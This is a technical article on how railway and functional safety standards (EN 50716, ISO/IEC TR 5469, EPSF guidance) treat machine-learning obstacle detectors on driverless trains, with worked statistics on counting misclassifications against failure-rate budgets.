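| Entry | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3: AI for fault correction | No such grade | No advice | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
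| EN 50716: AI and machine learning | No advice | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A supplier may still use a technique that is "not recommended" but has to explain why in the project's quality documents. Some other functional safety standards forbid AI outright, according to ISO/IEC. If the railway allows the detector in the running example 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the function is SIL 1 and the advice against machine learning applies.

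The entry has affected work such as safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains that ran from 2022 to 2025. Its members included the manufacturer Siemens Mobility and three TÜV inspection companies. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, who describe the project in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, identified more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources with methods that might suit AI in safety functions. For most of these, they found too little reliable experience to recommend how to apply the methods at a particular SIL, and they read EN 50716 as explicit advice against using AI.

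The project still built its approach on EN 50129. Meller and colleagues argue that a learned system, like any other, needs development methods that prevent mistakes, tests that find them, and ways to control faults in operation. These are harder to provide for AI, so the project added newer methods from research.

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), of the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that AI currently serves only railway functions that are not safety-critical. They attribute this to strict standards and regulations. They add that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, and that this falls short of the rates for SILs. Their conclusion may well be right, but they compare accuracy, which is a share of inputs, with an hourly rate without accounting for how often the train meets obstacles.

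### What the draft amendment would change

The draft amendment of April 2026 would leave the advice in the table unchanged. CENELEC members had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and the planned publication date is 25 April 2027. CENELEC's reason for not relaxing the advice is that safety-critical industries such as the railways still lack mature, widely accepted standards for verifying and validating AI.

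Much of the draft concerns tools that developers use in the office, such as a language model that suggests test cases, rather than AI on the train. The table does not directly apply to these support tools, or to the production of source code or application data. The exception for application data probably does not cover a detector's weights, though a supplier might argue that they are like the entries in a braking table, because CENELEC describes the product of training as "trained software" and intends its table for functions that operate at run time.

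In the new guidance, CENELEC regards building the model and the training algorithm as conventional software engineering. If the function has a SIL, developers would need to follow the relevant requirements of EN 50716 for both. Developers of the platform that runs the trained software would probably follow the same standard.

Correct code can still run with poor weights, for example if the training images omit fallen trees. CENELEC writes that the overall software will need to reach an integrity level consistent with its function. A supplier therefore can't claim SIL 1 for the detection software merely because the platform and the code that multiplies the weights meet the measures for SIL 1. The supplier still has to apply the usual techniques, and has to add others for the learning process and the trained result.

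This guidance is in an informative annex and mostly spells out what follows from the existing rules, because a function's SIL has always applied to all of its software, including the harder parts.

### Four unsolved problems

CENELEC lists four challenges for machine learning in run-time software. It is not yet confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve any of them.

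Developers need training data that are complete and accurate enough. CENELEC wants the data to include enough cases to make it "sufficiently unlikely" that an unrepresented situation will occur in practice. This criterion is probabilistic, which is unusual in a standard that deals with software faults through development measures. It also makes whether the data are adequate depend on the route. A data set without snow might be sufficient for a line in southern Spain, but the same data and weights would be inadequate in northern Sweden.

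Verification is difficult because nobody can usefully inspect the structure of the trained software. If an ordinary program has a separate branch for speeds above 160 km/h and the testers never exceed 120 km/h, a coverage tool will report that the branch has not run. But a neural network performs much the same multiplications for every image, so a test can execute every line of the code without showing which obstacles the detector will miss. ISO/IEC explain more generally that the structure of conventional software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, which makes efficient testing possible, and that most AI derived from data lacks this correspondence.

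Developers use machine learning because it can produce answers for situations that they did not specify. This also makes validation difficult, because the validator has no complete set of rules to check the network against and has to rely on labelled examples and human judgement to decide whether it has learned the correct function.

CENELEC calls the remaining challenge "adversarial attacks and missing causality". An attacker can sometimes make a network give a completely different answer by changing an image so slightly that people do not notice. ISO/IEC report that stickers on real objects can have a similar effect. Missing causality can cause errors without an attacker, because training reinforces any pattern that accompanies the right label. If everyone on the track in the training images wears an orange vest, the detector may respond to the orange and miss a person in a grey coat.

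None of these problems involves parts that wear out. A note in EN 50716 classes any software fault as systematic. If a trained network is software, as the draft's wording implies, the fault behind a misclassification must also be systematic. This is probably the closest the railway software standard comes to settling the question, but it is still not very close, because the conclusion combines two passages that CENELEC wrote for other purposes.

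### Three classes of AI technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469 was published in January 2024. It explains the issues and suggests methods but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot prove a detector safe by complying with it. Its most influential idea is a classification of AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can be applied to it.

| Class | Are existing standards enough? | Example from the obstacle detector |
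|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | The library that carries out the multiplications |
| II | Only in part, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction | The trained network, if such methods exist for it |
| III | No, and no known methods can fill the gap | The trained network, if they do not |

ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall into Class II or Class III, but would allow a simpler model into Class I if engineers could understand and verify its parameters. The class therefore depends on the available methods as well as on the network. A Class III detector could move to Class II with the same weights if researchers found a reliable way to verify it.

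ISO/IEC also grade how a system uses AI. A detector that commands the brakes would be at usage level A1, which covers AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a separate safety system has to act. For Class II technology at any level from A1 to C, developers would need an appropriate set of requirements, and the AI could learn only during development. For Class III technology, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods at any of these levels.

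A supplier could therefore hope to justify a Class II detector but not a Class III one. A detector is Class II rather than Class III if additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction, and the supplier and the assessor are likely to disagree about whether they can.

### Measures against systematic failures, with statistics added

ISO/IEC mostly treat machine-learning errors as systematic failures. They propose extending the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI. They also consider extra attention to "systematic capability" inevitable, meaning confidence that systematic failures will not prevent the system from doing its job. They treat random hardware failures separately, as a problem AI shares with ordinary software. They recommend systematic verification and validation even when a network's outputs seem probabilistic.

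ISO/IEC do not hold this position consistently. They write that complex, incompletely defined environments create a "new type of uncertainty" beyond current functional safety assessments. They warn that both systematic and random errors can occur during training, but they define only systematic failure. An unlucky training seed might be one such random error, although the misses it causes in service are systematic.

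The report also has a clause on statistical evaluation, in which developers specify the operating conditions, test the system, and calculate a confidence interval for its maximum error rate. Suppose the detector in the running example misses 10 obstacles in 10,000 independent test encounters. If those encounters are a fair sample of the ones in service, the developers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1.7 in 1,000. ISO/IEC stress that such a limit is not a hard upper bound and depends on how closely the test data resemble the data in service.

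They also suggest including more examples of rare events that could do great harm, so that their frequency reflects their risk. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the test data less like ordinary service. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in snow, where the detector misses 5% of obstacles, and it misses 0.05% of obstacles in the other 99%. The overall miss rate is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001

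or about one in 1,000. If snow makes up half of the test encounters, the detector will miss about 25 in 1,000 during the test. To estimate the rate in service, the developers have to calculate the two miss rates separately and weight each by how common its conditions are on the railway.

ISO/IEC suggest analysing the AI technology first and then treating it as a normal mathematical model, but with probabilistic behaviour. They cite *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) as a comparable analysis. The paper proposes counting an AI system's errors towards the allowance for dangerous random failures. ISO/IEC do not endorse counting them this way, but they accept the statistics as something to consider when justifying Class II and Class III technology, so a supplier could measure a miss rate and still call the misses systematic.

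### Revisions in progress

The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition and address AI in its scope, using the term "software technology class". The scope statement in a draft from BSI, the British standards body, includes Class I algorithms, and Class II algorithms when combined with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the technical report. It does not mention Class III, so a network for which nobody knows adequate methods would appear to fall outside the standard.

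The new edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is close to completion. Part 2 reached the final draft stage on 29 May 2026, and IEC's catalogue lists 13 November 2026 as the close of the final vote on Part 7.

TS 22440 seems to be further behind. Part 1, which ISO/IEC registered as a new project in May 2024, will contain requirements for AI in safety-related functions, for use alongside functional safety standards. Part 3, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when its comment period ended on 11 April 2026. If IEC finishes first, its standard will cover Class II technology by referring to requirements that are not yet final.

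Publication would not directly affect railway signalling suppliers, who do not have to show compliance with IEC 61508. EN 50716's advice against machine learning would still apply until CENELEC changed it.

### What the French safety authority would ask for

A safety authority has to decide whether a train may run even when the standards are incomplete. The French authority, Établissement Public de Sécurité Ferroviaire (EPSF), published its early thinking on authorising systems that use machine learning in a 2023 note, *Artificial intelligence*. EPSF describes the note as a contribution to debate and says that it has no expertise in machine learning. The French national rules and interoperability specifications then contained no requirements on the subject.

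EPSF would authorise the whole vehicle, not the detector on its own, so which errors matter depends on how the train responds to them. In its example, a camera system reports a human, an animal, a tree, a rock, smoke or no obstacle. The train brakes for the first four, but for smoke from a trackside fire it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed so that it does not stop beside the flames. Mistaking a person for a tree is harmless because the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. The safety case therefore needs to establish how reliable the system's "no obstacle" and "smoke" reports are, and can largely ignore confusion among the other four.

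For a perception system that is directly involved in a safety function, EPSF wants the supplier to determine a maximum probability of wrong outputs that could lead to a hazard, and to include it in the safety demonstration for the complete system. EPSF calls the property "accuracy", meaning that an output is both correct and on time. It chose the word to avoid confusion with the usual vocabulary of operational safety, so it does not classify a wrong output as a random or a systematic failure in the note.

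EPSF separates errors specific to machine learning from calculation errors caused by hardware. The learning errors can come from an unsuitable model, unrepresentative training data, or training that ends with mediocre weights. These errors look systematic because all three causes arise during development, but EPSF still wants a probability for their combined effect.

This separation differs from the standards' distinction between random and systematic failures. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by EPSF staff (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues), groups defects in the programming language with hardware errors. A language defect is systematic and many hardware errors are random, but both kinds of error can affect any software.

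Boucault and colleagues also explain that the authority expects the safety demonstration to be partly statistical because a formal demonstration of a learned system's accuracy is difficult to envisage with current methods. They do not say how many tests a supplier would need to meet a given safety target.

The target could be very strict. EPSF cites a European regulation on risk assessment, No 402/2013, under which a supplier need not reduce a risk further once the probability of the function's failure is no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour if a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, or 10⁻⁷ per hour if it could directly cause a critical one. At 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, the detector in the running example would exceed these limits by factors of 1,000 and 10. The regulation permits a less strict target if the applicant can show that the railway will maintain its existing level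 of safety.

EPSF would also require the operator to monitor accuracy after authorisation, since it could decline if, for instance, a camera ages or the railway introduces a new type of signal. After an accident, investigators would have to be able to reproduce what the system did, using the same weights and recorded inputs, and have the skills and tools to explain the result. Such a replay relies on the system being deterministic, which is also an argument for classifying its errors as systematic.

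### Agreement, conflict and silence

The standards and safety authorities broadly agree that developers should write a learned detector's code with the usual discipline and that engineers should analyse its hardware faults in the usual way. CENELEC, ISO/IEC and EPSF all consider this insufficient for the trained network and want evidence about the data as well as the code. None of them describes a misclassification on working hardware as a random hardware failure. The IET guidance has a section called "Avoiding systematic errors due to data".

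The published standards and safety authorities disagree about whether a supplier should attempt a learned safety function. With enough additional methods, a detector might qualify as Class II under the ISO/IEC scheme and partly meet EPSF's requirements. CENELEC's advice against machine learning would still apply to the same detector at SIL 1, although the supplier could try to justify an exception.

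The more serious conflict is over how to count missed obstacles. Under EN 50129, a supplier who classes the misses as systematic and follows the measures for the SIL counts them as zero. EPSF wants their probability in the safety demonstration. Suppose the detector's tolerable rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour and its hardware causes silent wrong answers at the illustrative rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the supplier counts only the hardware, the detector passes by a wide margin. If the supplier adds the 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, the total is 1.0016 × 10⁻⁶ and the detector narrowly fails. EPSF does not say that a supplier should add the misses to the random-failure budget, but its approach would not let the supplier leave them out of the safety demonstration.

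Existing standards have tables of measures for conventional software at each SIL, but neither CENELEC's draft nor the ISO/IEC report has one for training data and trained weights. A supplier can't look up how many fallen trees the training images should include at SIL 2, or how much stricter the labelling checks should be at SIL 4. European law does not supply these details either. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses of AI to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, with obligations for transparency, traceability and human oversight, but they think the Act and the technical standards together do not give clear guidelines for safety-critical railway applications.

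## Can misclassifications be charged to the random-failure budget?

In 2020, Braband and Schäbe proposed a way to count missed obstacles: a learned system's errors should use up part of the allowance for dangerous random failures, even when the hardware is healthy. Jens Braband worked for the train and signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Hendrik Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, a company that assesses such equipment. Their proposal leaves the total allowance unchanged, so the hardware has to manage with less:

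dangerous hardware failures + dangerous misclassifications ≤ tolerable limit

Suppose the obstacle detector has a TFFR of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the supplier allocates half to the hardware and half to the trained network. If the detector encounters one obstacle per 1,000 hours, the network can miss at most one in 2,000 obstacles to stay within its share of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The detector in the running example misses one in 1,000, so it exceeds that share.

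The supplier can split the budget unevenly. If the hardware gives silent wrong answers only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, nearly the whole budget can go to the network. The detector would then comfortably meet a TFFR of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is also in the SIL 1 band.

### A network as a fitted curve

Braband and Schäbe first explain that analysts assign a function's SIL based on what happens if the function fails, treating the equipment as a black box. Obstacle detection therefore needs the same SIL whether a neural network or a conventional program performs it, and only the way of demonstrating that SIL may differ.

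They argue that the box contains a statistical model. The simplest example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points by choosing the slope and height that minimise the squared distances from the points to the line. Training a neural network is similar, but the curve is much more flexible and has perhaps millions of adjustable numbers instead of two.

To illustrate what can go wrong, they use four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have almost the same averages, spreads, correlation and fitted line, but only one looks like a scatter of points around a line. In another, the points follow a curve. In a third, one stray point tilts the line. In the last, every point but one has the same horizontal position, so the remaining point alone determines the slope.

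Braband and Schäbe conclude from these examples that the model must be able to fit the true relationship and the data must represent the conditions of use. They also conclude that developers need a way to detect outliers and must justify how they measure the quality of the fit. A detector could have an excellent average score even if all its snow images came from one afternoon at one station, a situation similar to that of the data set whose slope depends on a single point.

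To show that a network can fit the true relationship, they turn to a theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\varphi(w_i^{T}x+b_i)$$

where *x* is the input, φ is a fixed curve, and training sets the numbers *v*, *w* and *b*. With enough terms, *F* can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Braband and Schäbe therefore suggest a network with a single hidden layer and a large *N*.

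This answers only a small part of the question. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a limited set of images will find them. It also assumes that a continuous function separates the classes, which Braband and Schäbe admit is hard to justify in general.

*How to Properly Apply Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäbe and Shubinsky, 2024) requires that either the model classify all of its training data correctly or the developers be able to calculate the error probability well. The paper gives this requirement because a misclassified training point probably has neighbours that the model also gets wrong. But a perfect score on the training data would not be enough. The paper compares models with such scores to weather models that describe past weather well but predict future weather badly.

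### From statistics to the budget

A fitted model's weights depend on the training sample, so another thousand images would have given a detector slightly different weights and slightly different mistakes. Braband and Schäbe therefore assign the model a failure probability. They read IEC 61508 as requiring a predictable system, in which development measures make systematic failures negligible and random failures are sufficiently rare. A learned model is only statistically predictable, so they classify its errors as random failures, while conventional software keeps the usual failure probability of zero.

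The supplier would then disclose the model to the assessor, who would check it against established theory and equivalent models, as with a braking curve. The supplier would assign part of the random-failure budget to the model's errors. After that, the assessor would treat it like any other complicated mathematical model, except that its behaviour is probabilistic. Somebody would also have to check that the data are representative, verify the chain from data to action, and validate the whole system.

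Checking the model takes most of the work and gets harder as the model becomes more flexible. Braband and Schäbe considered relying on failure-free operation instead, but thought it would be too hard to accumulate the necessary operating hours.

### An example with two groups

They demonstrate the calculation on a device that measures one number, *X*, for each object and classifies the object as "left" or "right". Measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean *m*_L and standard deviation σ_L, and measurements of right objects follow one with mean *m*_R and standard deviation σ_R. The device outputs "left" if *X* is at most a threshold *z*, and "right" otherwise.

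To apply this to the train, let *X* measure how empty the track looks, with "left" meaning an obstacle and "right" meaning clear track. The dangerous error is an obstacle that scores above *z*. Its probability is

$$\alpha=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

where Φ(*u*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *u*. The probability of a false alarm on clear track is Φ((*z* − *m*_R)/σ_R).

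IEC 61508 allows a SIL 1 function at most 0.1 dangerous failures per demand in low-demand use. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 of this to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the miss probability that the designer accepts if the assumed limits on the mean and standard deviation hold, and γ is the probability allowed for each of the two limits being wrong. The sum covers the worst case, in which the device misses every obstacle if either limit is wrong.

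Suppose the developers know that the values for obstacles are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then need only *z* = 1.96, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.5% of the time.

Normally they would have to estimate both numbers. Suppose they measure *n* = 100 obstacles and happen to get a sample mean *m̂* of exactly 0 and a sample standard deviation *s* of exactly 1. The true mean could be higher or the true spread wider, and either would put more obstacles above the threshold. The cautious choice is therefore an upper limit for each:

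$$m_L^{+}=\hat m+t_{n-1,\,1-\gamma}\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=0+\frac{2.276}{10}\approx 0.228$$

$$\sigma_L^{+}=s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{n-1,\,\gamma}}}=\sqrt{\frac{99}{70.17}}\approx 1.188$$

The value 2.276 comes from the *t* distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, which lies below it with probability 0.9875. The value 70.17 comes from the chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, which lies below it with probability 0.0125. (Anyone checking this against the 2020 paper will find the signs in the limits for the means reversed, although the text gives the right directions.) The threshold becomes

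*z* = 0.228 + 1.96 × 1.188 ≈ 2.56

The higher threshold causes more false alarms. If clear track has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the share of clear track that the device reports as an obstacle rises from about 2% to 7%.

### Repeating the calculation for SIL 4

Braband and Schäbe give the corresponding limit for SIL 4, 10⁻⁴ per demand, and leave the calculation to the reader. With the same proportions, the algorithm gets 5 × 10⁻⁵, α is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. A known distribution gives a threshold of 4.06. With 100 samples, the upper limits are 0.442 for the mean and 1.401 for the standard deviation, so

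*z* = 0.442 + 4.056 × 1.401 ≈ 6.12

| Case | Threshold | False alarms on clear track |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, distribution known | 1.96 | 2% |
| SIL 1, 100 samples | 2.56 | 7% |
| SIL 4, distribution known | 4.06 | 52% |
| SIL 4, 100 samples | 6.12 | 98% |

A train that brakes for 98% of clear track is safe but useless. With 10,000 samples, the SIL 4 threshold falls to about 4.22, but the train still brakes for 59% of clear track. More data removes most of the penalty for uncertainty but doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups.

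Part of the penalty comes from Braband and Schäbe's method, which sets separate limits for the mean and standard deviation to keep the computation simple and is very cautious as a result. Averaged over all possible samples of 100, their SIL 1 rule would miss only about 0.6% of obstacles, although 5% is allowed. A standard prediction limit, which handles both uncertainties together, would need a threshold of only 1.67 for SIL 1 and 4.08 for SIL 4.

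An assessor might still prefer the cautious version, because a prediction limit averages over lucky and unlucky samples, but the railway will install a threshold calculated from just one. If that sample was unlucky, the threshold will be too low on every train until someone changes it.

Treating the whole sum as random also obscures the difference between separate failures and a shared one. A hardware failure rate describes separate events, in which one relay sticks and the others keep working. The term 2γ, half of the algorithm's share, describes a single mistake that the whole fleet would have in common, such as an unlucky training seed. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that their use of γ is Bayesian, meaning it expresses a degree of belief about the true values. Adding it to α gives a reasonable probability of a miss at the next encounter, but does not show how misses would be distributed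 across the fleet.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The example works because the developers know that both groups follow a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason and say that a practical application would have to justify the assumption. The assumption matters a great deal at SIL 4, because the threshold lies far beyond almost every value in the sample.

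Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is unusual, such as a dark tarpaulin, and always scores above the threshold. The miss probability is then at least 10⁻³, or 40 times the SIL 4 value of α. But a sample of 100 obstacles has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the developers would probably see an ordinary bell curve and set their threshold at 6.12. Nobody knows the distribution for camera images.

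The limits also account only for chance variation in sampling, not for a sample taken under the wrong conditions. A hundred obstacles filmed in July could give the same threshold of 2.56 but would provide little evidence of how the system performs in November fog. Braband and Schäbe require the training data to represent the environment, including its changes, and all copies of the system to operate in similar environments.

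Then there is the unit. The limit of 0.1 is a probability per demand, whereas the railway table uses hourly rates. If the detector on the driverless train missed 5% of obstacles, as the SIL 1 example allows, it would have

0.05 misses per encounter × 10⁻³ encounters per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour

This is five times the upper end of the railway SIL 1 band. The method can also work with an hourly budget, and *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) assigns the model a share of the TFFR instead.

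The later paper also describes a statistical method that does not need a known distribution. Developers freeze the model and test it on *n* representative cases. If it makes no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that its error probability is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for large *n*. To support a share of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the detector would have to pass 6,000 independent encounters without a miss. Trains would need about six million operating hours to meet that many obstacles by chance, so most of the encounters would have to be staged or simulated.

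Braband and Schäbe warn that reusing the same recordings does not really make a sample larger. They suggest recombining parts of sensor recordings to create new objects, or simulating from a model fitted to the data, though simulation helps only if the model is suitable. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) accepts that an image classifier in a safety-critical system has a maximum failure rate, like any other component, but doubts that developers can ever collect enough images.

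For the higher SILs, Braband and Schäbe expect testing to be impractical and want an analytical argument. They point to data transmission, where engineers can calculate the risk of an undetected error because they have a useful model of how errors arise. A comparable argument for a detector would need at least a partial model of how the images arise. Such a model may be possible for sensors whose data follow simple physical laws, but it is hard to imagine one that covers everything that could end up on a railway line.

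### Does the budget replace the other measures?

EN 50129 requires the supplier to follow measures against systematic failures as well as meet a numerical target. Braband and Schäbe do not dispute this. In the 2022 paper, they require proof that the software, and the training tools where relevant, meet the requirements for the SIL. They also want validation in the complete system and a period of safety qualification testing.

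They expect the software requirements to be easy to fulfil because the program only implements a relatively simple formula. This is plausible for the code that multiplies the weights, but those requirements don't address wrong labels or missing images. The paper requires representative data and clear rules on outliers, which deals with some of these problems, but it doesn't specify how strict these requirements should be at each SIL.

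Braband and Schäbe also concede in the 2022 paper that if the model makes an error during validation, it will make the same error whenever the same data occur, and probably on similar data too. They write that this "could be interpreted as a systematic error". They ask whether a railway may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain data, or must exclude such data or insist on an error-free validation. They think the railway may have to tolerate some errors, because an error-free validation would not help if errors appeared later in service.

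This fits poorly with the same paper's statement that the AI "is not deterministic". The paper deals only with models that stay unchanged after training, which are normally deterministic. However, the proposal doesn't depend on that statement, because a supplier can assign a probability to missed obstacles and subtract it from the budget without deciding that they are random failures.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, come very close to charging misclassifications to the random-failure budget for driverless freight trains. Their fault tree for a missed obstacle includes temporary and permanent hardware faults and the detector's remaining failures to recognise certain obstacles, which they explicitly call systematic. They leave out other systematic faults on the assumption that the software meets SIL 4.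 The total must stay below a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Unlike Braband and Schäbe, they think the existing railway standards cannot be used to validate a learned detector, and they use an American standard for autonomous products instead.

In aviation, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly gives a learned function both a required failure probability and a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. According to the paper, the European aviation regulator EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but insufficient. Pai calls the errors systematic but still converts an aircraft's numerical safety targets into performance requirements for its sign detector. Pai warns that these requirements are too optimistic because they do not yet cover false positives and false classifications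 in individual images.

### Arguments over the label

Other authors agree with Braband and Schäbe that software can no longer be assumed to have only systematic faults. KAN (2021), a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, considers that assumption untenable for most machine-learning methods and gives the example of an algorithm that continues to learn in use. Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022), in *VEDLIoT*, reject it because deep learning is probabilistic and nobody can guarantee that a network will perform as intended.

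Neither argument is very strong for a frozen detector. KAN's example is about models that keep changing, which Braband and Schäbe exclude. Complex conventional programs lack a guarantee just as networks do.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes the opposite view, that software failures are systematic and that measuring a software component's safety through random failures is technically infeasible and reveals little about design problems. "Infeasible" seems too strong for a detector, which developers can test on thousands of encounters. The second objection is more persuasive. If a detector misses 10 obstacles in 10,000 encounters, it uses the same amount of the budget whether the ten have nothing in common or are all crouching track workers. If they are all crouching track workers, the developers have found a design fault and should fix it,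 even if the total is within the budget.

A supplier could deal with this by setting limits for separate groups of obstacles as well as for the total. Braband and Schäbe make a related point. They say that developers must weight errors by importance, not just count them, but that this may be difficult with large, complex data sets.

### A challenge for students

Braband and Schäbe wrote that several questions remained and might be answerable only for a particular application. Even their very simple example needed complicated mathematics, so they recommended restricting the types of model used in critical systems. They also described ways to avoid needing a SIL for the model, such as having a simpler conventional system check its dangerous decisions. CLEARSY (2026) suggests a similar safety controller for railways on the grounds that trained models can always contain systematic errors.

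The 2020 paper ends with a research challenge. Someone receives a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and may choose any method to classify new points. The decision is safety-related, and the person is not told how the points arose. Under what assumptions can that person make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, and how could anyone check those assumptions in practice? The paper argues that if nobody can solve this problem, at least some kinds of AI algorithm are unusable for safety-related applications.

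In 2021, Siemens turned the challenge into a student competition, which it described as a game between two players. An assessor secretly chooses a region of a square and a probability distribution, then draws points from that distribution. Points inside the region are red and the rest are green. A safety expert sees the coloured points and has to supply a classifier and an upper limit on the probability that it will misclassify the next point. Calling a red point green is dangerous, as it would be with a railway signal, while calling a green point red only causes delay.

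The rules removed many difficulties that a real obstacle detector would face. Every label was correct and the two classes did not overlap, so there was no equivalent of an ambiguous image in fog. Siemens suggested that an error probability of 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses. The detector in the running example has a miss probability of 10⁻³ per encounter.

Even so, the safety expert's task is hard, because the assessor could hide a tiny red island that contains one point in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 points has about a 90% chance of including none from the island, and no classifier could then learn that the island exists. The expert could rule out such an island only by assumption, for example that the red region has no pieces below a certain size. That assumption might be defensible for the colour of a signal lamp but would be much harder to defend for obstacles.

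None of the 32 entries contained a theoretical argument that met the target of one error in 1,000. In more than half, the classifier did worse on new data than the team had predicted. This suggests that an assessor should be wary of a calculated error probability until someone has checked it on fresh data. It doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable, since the entrants were students with a few months to work on it.

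### Later versions of the proposal

Schäbe has kept the idea of splitting the budget but changed how he describes the errors. Schäbe and Shubinsky classify wrong decisions by an AI algorithm as an additional category of dangerous failures, alongside hardware and software failures. They still allocate part of the tolerable rate to the model, and they note that the hardware therefore has to be better than in a conventional system.

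How much better depends on the target. If the TFFR is 10⁻⁹ per hour, hardware that fails silently 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour exceeds the budget on its own, so the supplier would have to improve it before allocating any of the budget to the model. Schäbe and Shubinsky recommend using AI mainly as an assistant whose results a developer checks, which avoids the need for such a proof.

*Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems* (Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe, 2024) describes a control system for shunting locomotives that combines machine vision with a train protection device and a human driver. These parts check and back up one another, with the aim of raising the system from SIL 2 to SIL 3. From experience with prototypes, Shubinsky and colleagues had concluded that automatic systems could not yet be fully trusted to protect a train without an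 operator.

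## Can a deterministic detector have a failure rate?

A frozen detector gives the same answer every time it receives the same images, but it can still have a failure rate because which images it will receive is uncertain. A supplier needs that rate to count missed obstacles against a budget. Software engineers argued about whether a deterministic program could have a failure rate long before anyone proposed putting a neural network on a train. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published one of the standard papers on measuring the reliability of critical software in 1993, and they and their successors are fairly clear that it can, because its inputs are uncertain even if its response to each one is fixed.

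### A fixed fault at unpredictable times

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading". "Systematic" correctly describes the fault mechanism, since a program that fails on some input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault. But users care about the failure process, meaning when and how often failures occur in service, and this is uncertain because nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive. Littlewood concludes that systematic failures have to be described with probabilities, just as random ones do.

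Suppose the wrong entry in the braking table covers one steep gradient at one speed, and a train runs down that gradient at that speed once in 10,000 hours on average. The train therefore brakes late about 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Every late braking has the same cause, and an engineer could reproduce it. Yet someone with only a list of the dates when the train braked late could not tell whether the cause was a wrong table entry or a relay that sometimes sticks.

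### Deriving the rate

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, express this argument mathematically. They represent the systematic nature of software failures with a function that depends only on the input and equals 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

For the detector, let *x* be the whole sequence of images from one encounter. Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the detector misses the obstacle in that sequence and 0 if it doesn't, and let π(*x*) be the probability of the sequence under the operating profile. The probability of a miss per encounter is

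$$p=\sum_x \pi(x)\,m(x)$$

Pai uses the same sum for single images. Chance enters only through π. The sequences with *m*(*x*) = 1 make up the failure region, and *p* is the probability that an encounter falls in it. For any particular sequence, the detector either always misses the obstacle or always detects it, so a miss probability of one in 1,000 describes the mix of encounters as a whole.

The book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains the same idea with an urn of balls. Each ball is labelled with an input, and more frequent inputs appear on more balls. A ball is black if the program fails on that input and white otherwise. If 1,000 balls in a million are black, random draws with replacement will produce a black ball once in 1,000 draws on average, even though no ball ever changes colour.

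With ν encounters per hour, the rate of dangerous misses is λ = ν*p*, which gives the same 10⁻⁶ per hour as before.

Suppose also that encounters arrive independently at a steady rate and that each is drawn independently from the operating profile. The misses then form a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events with a constant average rate, and the chance of no miss in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would miss an obstacle about once every two years and have a 61% chance of no misses in a given year.

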